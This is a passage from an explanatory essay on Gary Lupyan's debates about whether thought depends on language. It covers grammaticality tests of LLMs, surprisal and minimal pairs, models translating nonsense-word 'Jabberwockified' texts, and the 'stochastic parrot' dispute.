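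The network responds to speech, writing and sign, and to both grammar and word meaning. It responds little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code, think about what someone else believes, or judge the meaning of objects and events in pictures. Other networks handle these tasks, including one for demanding tasks in general and one for reasoning about other minds.

People with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, provide a second kind of evidence. Some with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes and understand what another person believes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites new findings from people with aphasia which suggest that logical reasoning does not depend on natural language. Conversely, Fedorenko and her colleagues note that people with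 some genetic conditions have nearly typical language but impaired reasoning.

On numbers, they accept that people can compress a group of nine objects into the word *nine*, but reply that the numeral *9* can do the same, and that mathematics with such symbols does not engage the language network. This shows that an adult can calculate without using number words at that moment, but not how the adult came to understand *9*. If people could have learned it through other symbols from the start, Lupyan's argument would be about symbols that people inherit from their culture, of which words are only the most common kind.

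*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) applied the evidence from the brain to AI. The researchers distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom *are* asleep", despite the singular *bedroom* just before the verb, is formal competence. Working out whether the dogs need a walk draws on functional competence, which includes reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding.

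Mahowald, Fedorenko and their co-authors found that LLMs had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Their examples of failure, such as GPT-3's difficulty with three-digit addition, are now out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them. Formal and functional competence are different kinds of ability, whether or not a model has both. The researchers thought a model trained only on language might in principle acquire much functional competence, and they cited evidence that, in adults, knowing particular number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers.

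### Do separate brain areas mean independent abilities?

Lupyan and his co-authors accept that the brain areas are separate but deny that this makes thought independent of language. They argue that as people become skilled at language, processes such as handling grammar become specialised and come to use their own brain areas. Other abilities may still have depended on language while they developed. They compare this to an LLM that can both make verbs agree with nouns and diagnose patients. The two tasks probably use different mechanisms inside the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that its ability to diagnose has nothing to do with language.

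The logic is sound, because a brain scan taken during arithmetic shows only which areas are working at the time and cannot show what the person needed to learn arithmetic. The comparison with LLMs is less useful as evidence about people. Everyone knows that a text-trained model learned medicine from text, but the two sides disagree about how much of human thinking comes from language.

Both sides draw evidence about development from deaf children who grow up without access to a sign language. Lupyan and his colleagues emphasise that these children struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds, while Fedorenko and her colleagues emphasise that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains, although some abilities develop late. These findings are compatible if language helps greatly but is not strictly necessary, though they do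 not show why it helps. A child without language lacks words to think with and also misses most of what other people could tell them, and Fedorenko's group would expect missing that information to do harm on its own.

The evidence from aphasia is also mixed. Lupyan and his colleagues cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Strokes often damage neighbouring areas too, so a poor result may not be due to the loss of language. A clear case of preserved reasoning is more informative, but it can show only that language isn't necessary for that reasoning, not that words never make thinking faster or easier. The philosopher Guy Dove expressed this more moderate view to The New York Times (2024), saying that people do not need language to have thoughts but that it can enhance them, as when someone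 thinks about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it.

Lupyan's reply is therefore most convincing for what people learn through language over the years. It is weaker for his older claim, the label-feedback hypothesis, that names also influence perception and categorisation from moment to moment. If they do, brain activity should show some trace of the names while people judge pictures, but the language network barely responds during such tasks, which is a problem for the hypothesis. He and his co-authors point to his experiments in which hearing a word helped people see hidden objects, but these do not show that names affect perception when nobody speaks. The paper also cites the benefit of names for learning categories, but that finding has replicated poorly so far.

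The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Lupyan and his colleagues describe their opponents as holding that language is "strictly communicative", but Fedorenko's group wrote "primarily" and called language a powerful means of passing on cultural knowledge. Lupyan and his colleagues claim that the abstractions people learn from language help them build the internal models they think with, not that people think in words. Fedorenko's group considers the evidence for this help complex and controversial.

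They disagree more directly about formal and functional competence. Lupyan and colleagues wrote in the preprint's reading list that LLMs' performance fails to support the distinction, and they still argue in the published paper that specialised circuits do not justify it. This goes further than their reasoning requires, because two abilities can differ in kind even if one helped to produce the other. Researchers have begun to look for the division inside the models, as in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026). Finding separate circuits would support the distinction, but it would not show that a model could have learned arithmetic just as well from something other than language.

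Lupyan and his co-authors also note that many LLMs solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, a process the researchers compare to inner speech. At the 2025 symposium, Thomas Griffiths of Princeton described tasks on which writing out steps made models do worse. Even where the steps help, it remains unclear whether the computation behind them is linguistic, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* points out.

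## What have his own tests of language models found, and does he call the models intelligent?

Mahowald, Fedorenko and their co-authors judged that LLMs had a nearly human command of English grammar. In December 2023, three researchers in Spain and Germany published results that suggested otherwise, and Lupyan joined a group that challenged those results.

### Do the models know grammar?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT. They used 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight points of grammar, and half broke a rule. They asked each model about each sentence ten times: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

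The models gave the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three-quarters of their answers were yes, so they accepted most of the sentences, both grammatical and ungrammatical. When a model was asked about the same sentence ten times, on average nearly two of its answers differed from its more frequent answer. Eighty native speakers did no better than the models on grammatical sentences, but they were far more accurate and consistent on ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules.

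Lupyan and his co-authors objected that the question tests two things at once, a command of grammar and an understanding of what "grammatically correct" means. Their reply, by Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, measured the first without the second. Multiplying the probabilities that an LLM gives to the words in a sentence, each based on the words before it, yields the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers usually convert this into surprisal:

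surprisal = −log P(sentence)

A high surprisal means that the model gives the sentence a low probability, but improbable sentences can be grammatical. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an older model. GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^(−49) and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^(−55), which is 64 times lower. The second sentence is grammatical but has rarer words.

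Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with *is*. Hu and colleagues wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences and checked whether the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Davinci2 and davinci3 almost always did for seven of the eight points of grammar. The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, on which people had also scored below chance. The higher a sentence's surprisal was compared with its partner's, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67.

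The group also repeated the original test, this time giving the models the same instructions as people. In the original, people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models could answer at length. With the same instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Davinci2 and davinci3 stayed close to chance, although their probabilities had distinguished the same kinds of sentences almost perfectly. This contrast is good evidence that asking a model about grammar can miss what it has learned.

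GPT-4's higher scores depend on how Dentella's team labelled the sentences, so they do not make it more like a person. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the team counted as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues argued that such disagreements reflect real differences between speakers. If so, the higher scores mean only that GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than ordinary speakers do.

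Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched one to compare it with. They argued that if surprisal reflects grammar, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58–60% of the sentences correctly. They added that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from their own study. They also objected that Hu's team had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in the right letter. They gave only this example and did not say how much stricter marking would lower the scores.

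Several members of Hu's team later explained why no cut-off should work. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence as a message that someone has put into words, either correctly or with an error. In simplified form:

log P(sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(wording, given the message)

The sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so the message term cancels when researchers subtract one sentence's log probability from the other's, and the remaining difference reflects grammar. Unrelated sentences have different messages, and that difference can outweigh a grammatical error. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people on Earth seldom talk about several moons. The researchers confirmed their predictions, including the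 overlap between good and bad sentences, on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

This answers the objection about cut-offs, but the 2024 retest did not address the finding that the models' answers were unstable. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a follow-up that used the same measures of stability, found ChatGPT-4 more consistent than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Dentella's team had also warned that if researchers dismiss every human test as unsuitable for LLMs, no result could count against the models. The warning is fair, and the best response is that GPT-4 did well when researchers asked it directly.

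### Is it enough to use language well?

Lupyan (2025) went further in *Large language models have learned to use language*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. Critics had faulted LLMs for failing to draw a sentence's structure as a tree in the style of minimalist syntax, a theory from the tradition of Noam Chomsky. Lupyan called this argument absurd, since a five-year-old can use language very well without being able to draw such a tree. "What counts is use!" he wrote, adding "so much the worse for minimalist syntax" if a model can pass for a person in conversation without conforming to it.

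Linguists have long valued the ability to recognise sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, such as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Lupyan reported an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. One result was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". The participants then rated how meaningful the sentences were and guessed which ones came from an LLM. He found no significant difference between the ratings of human and LLM sentences. But he did not give the number of participants, and a small experiment could easily miss a real difference.

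In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. The ability to write these seemed to appear after a little further training on following instructions, even though the training examples included no judgments of grammar. Base models are also poor at conversation, and Lupyan wants to know whether the two weaknesses have a common cause.

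In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald agreed with him that LLMs "have learned to use language". They too reject questions about grammar as a test that models must pass to count as using language, partly because a model may answer them with different mechanisms from those it uses to write ordinary text. Mahowald had worked with Lupyan on the 2024 retest, so this support is not wholly independent. They also value linguistic theory more than Lupyan's remark about minimalist syntax might suggest. In their view, it still offers the best description of what speakers know, and the structures that LLMs assign to sentences are sometimes wrong.

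Even if fluent use shows that a system has learned a language, the system may not have learned it as people do. Another commentator, Resnik, compared LLMs to aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asked why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald replied that scientists would still learn a great deal from studying the aliens' brains. In another commentary, Wilcox and Newport estimated that an LLM is exposed to about 30 trillion words, compared with about 100 million for a person.

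### How do LLMs translate nonsense?

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words, but it keeps enough ordinary English for readers to guess that "the slithy toves" are creatures of some kind. Lupyan has tested how LLMs handle passages with far fewer clues. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) presented the first examples, which they call "Jabberwockified", in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. Agüera y Arcas is a researcher at Google, and the models they tried included Google's Gemini. Lupyan and Yang (2026) then published a larger study, *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*.

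To make a Jabberwockified text, a program separates each content word from its ending, replaces the stem with a random nonsense word and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". Each replaced word gets the same nonsense word throughout a passage. The program keeps articles, pronouns, prepositions, numerals, capitals, punctuation and most auxiliary verbs. The researchers then ask an LLM to translate the result into normal English.

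One example began as a Reddit post by a man who had bought *ontbijtspek*, or "breakfast bacon", in the Netherlands. He and his wife had each tried a little before he translated the package, and he wanted to know whether it was safe to eat raw. In the nonsense version, his question became "I was smeighthing if psive is veich sprebb in the Splud". OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about MSG, a flavour enhancer, in the United States. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then changed only "Splud" back to "Netherlands".

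| Detail | Original post | First translation | Translation with "Netherlands" restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Breakfast bacon | MSG | Smoked beef |
| Sold next to | Sandwich meats | Stir-fry seasonings | Sandwich meats |
| Where the writer looked for answers | Sources in English and Dutch | Google and Wikipedia | Sources in English and Dutch |
| Conflicting descriptions | The package says both "smoked" and "heat thoroughly" | The label says "seasoning", another source "flavor enhancer" | The label says "smoked", Wikipedia "raw beef" |

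Even the first translation preserved the story of an embarrassed shopper who tastes a food, reads the label too late and finds conflicting advice. The grammar provides much of that outline. For example, "my ghutch and I" suggests a partner or friend, and *sprebb*, which stands for *raw*, appears in both the opening and closing questions. The place name helps with other details. In a post about the Netherlands, "in both Frare and Nebb" probably means English and Dutch, and a puzzling food from a Dutch shop could well be a cold meat. Each guess narrows the options for the next, which connectionists call constraint satisfaction.

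Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that the only substantive difference left is beef instead of pork, which is a little generous because the model also invented the Wikipedia description and left out the instruction to heat the meat. Someone had posted the question only days before the test, so o3 could not have memorised it. But it could have learned from similar posts about food, and the researchers' explanation depends on such background knowledge.

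### How much of the meaning comes back?

Lupyan and Yang's test of GPT-5.1 on 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction gives a better idea of typical performance than the striking example of the bacon post. They scored each translation by converting it and the original into vectors and measuring their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they paired each translation with a random passage of the same genre. So the translations recovered something specific to each passage, but 0.59 does not mean that 59% of the meaning survived. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the right details and wrong gist.

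Translations became worse when the researchers removed auxiliary verbs, prepositions or punctuation, or when they removed capitals and numerals together. Surprisingly, average translation quality did not fall when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", which also removed information about which words were repeated, although some passages became impossible to recover and others came out better than before. Common words such as *think*, *know* and *want* were the easiest to recover, and nouns were among the hardest.

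Memorisation explains the most striking result. The model recovered only one passage almost word for word, with a score of 0.99, and that passage came from *Great Expectations*, which it had seen in training. To find out how much memory mattered elsewhere, Lupyan and Yang compared nine passages from sources known to be in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar texts scored 0.69 on average and the new ones 0.61. Nine pairs are too few to measure the benefit of memory precisely, but the essays, one of which scored 0.92, show that a model can recover meaning from text it has never seen.

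The models also invent plausible details to fill gaps. In a sports story, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly recognised the phrase "88 plonges for 884 spelchs", which kept its original numbers, as American football statistics. But it named the wrong teams and turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". Lupyan and Yang's instructions encouraged some guessing by telling the model to be specific and avoid placeholders such as "something". A reader with only the translation could not tell which parts the model had recovered and which it had made up.

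Only reasoning models could do this, and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Base models failed, and models that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason step by step did badly. This suggests that a model may need to propose a topic, test it against the rest of the text and try again, rather than simply recognise the passage by its grammatical "fingerprint". Lupyan and Yang say they have only a vague idea of the mechanism, and do not know whether the models identify the topic first or build up to it from smaller patterns.

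They call the models' performance superhuman but have not yet given people the same task. Their closest comparison is a 2019 experiment by De Luca and Lupyan, in which adults went through a Jabberwockified children's story of about 600 words once. Of these adults, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which had replaced *cricket*, while nobody who answered without the story did. This suggests that people can learn more from such texts than they might expect, but picking an answer from a list is much easier than translating a whole passage.

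### Are the models "stochastic parrots"?

The computational linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender thinks a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning from it. Lupyan called the phrase "an insult to people's intelligence", because it implies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users cannot tell competent language from parroting. This is a weak argument, because users can judge whether an answer is fluent and useful without knowing how the model produced it.

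The nonsense texts are stronger evidence. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas point out that nobody can look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" in a database, yet an LLM that saw it in context translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair", from an unpublished text. They also reverse the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning a degraded copy. In their view, LLMs have learned the patterns needed to sharpen a blurry text. Sharpening also fits the models' mistakes, because anything that sharpens a blurred image has to guess at details that are no longer there.

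Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and researcher on AI, replied in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness* that people fixate on the parrot in "stochastic parrot" and overlook the word "stochastic". He argued that Bender already accepts that LLMs learn the structure of language, so recovering text from structure does not refute her. He also objected that a machine can diagnose a patient or finish homework by calculating likely words, without thinking. He held that the meaning originates in the prompt, because a human author gives a nonsense text its structure. He still found it remarkable that the models could infer so much from so little.

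He is right that the experiments rule out only the crude version of the parrot claim, that the model repeats text it has seen. They do not show that the model understands what bacon is. Whether it could understand that without perception or action is the older question of grounding. But the prompt cannot explain everything either, because the nonsense post contained no word for meat or Dutch, and the model had to supply that knowledge itself. If "stochastic parrot" covers a system that can combine grammar with knowledge of Dutch groceries to interpret a new text, readers can no longer infer much from the phrase about what the system cannot do.

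### Pattern matching and intelligence

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas do not say outright that LLMs are intelligent, but they argue against a common reason for denying it, that the models are "merely" matching patterns. They write that pattern matching is "not an alternative to 'real' intelligence, but rather a key ingredient". As evidence that people also think by matching patterns, they cite Lupyan's finding that adults who know the rule for even numbers can still mistake 798 for an odd number. They find it ironic that George Boole devised his logic in the 1850s to describe human thought, but it proved most useful in machines that do what people find hard, such as applying a rule without regard to its content.

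People can do mathematics and build circuit boards. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas attribute this to tools that extend a pattern-matching mind, including numerals, diagrams, maps and language itself. Others, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, hold that real thinking has an algebraic core. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's argument succeeds against the view that pattern matching and thinking are opposites. It does not establish that LLMs think, because pattern matching could be only part of thinking, and "pattern matching" is a broad enough term to cover quite different processes in brains and machines.

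In 2023 Lupyan was more dismissive of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks. On Brain Inspired he called talk of it "kind of uninformed" because it relied on a shallow idea of human intelligence. People 50,000 years ago had the same brains as people today, he said, but would have done badly on an IQ test. He concluded that such tests measure skills a particular culture values and nothing general. He also doubted that AI would far surpass people soon after matching them. He said one could expect that in chess or Go, but not in natural intelligence, because it has no single scale.

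He added that LLMs were not yet "doing things in the world" as people and other animals do, so they were barely on the curve. This point is now largely out of date, because models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His comparison with animals still partly holds for physical action, since models do most of this work on computers. His objection to the word "general" does not depend on what the models can do.

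In his later papers on grammar and nonsense texts, he does not return to that objection or take a position on AI risk, alignment or regulation, though he and Agüera y Arcas mention that some people see LLMs as an existential threat.
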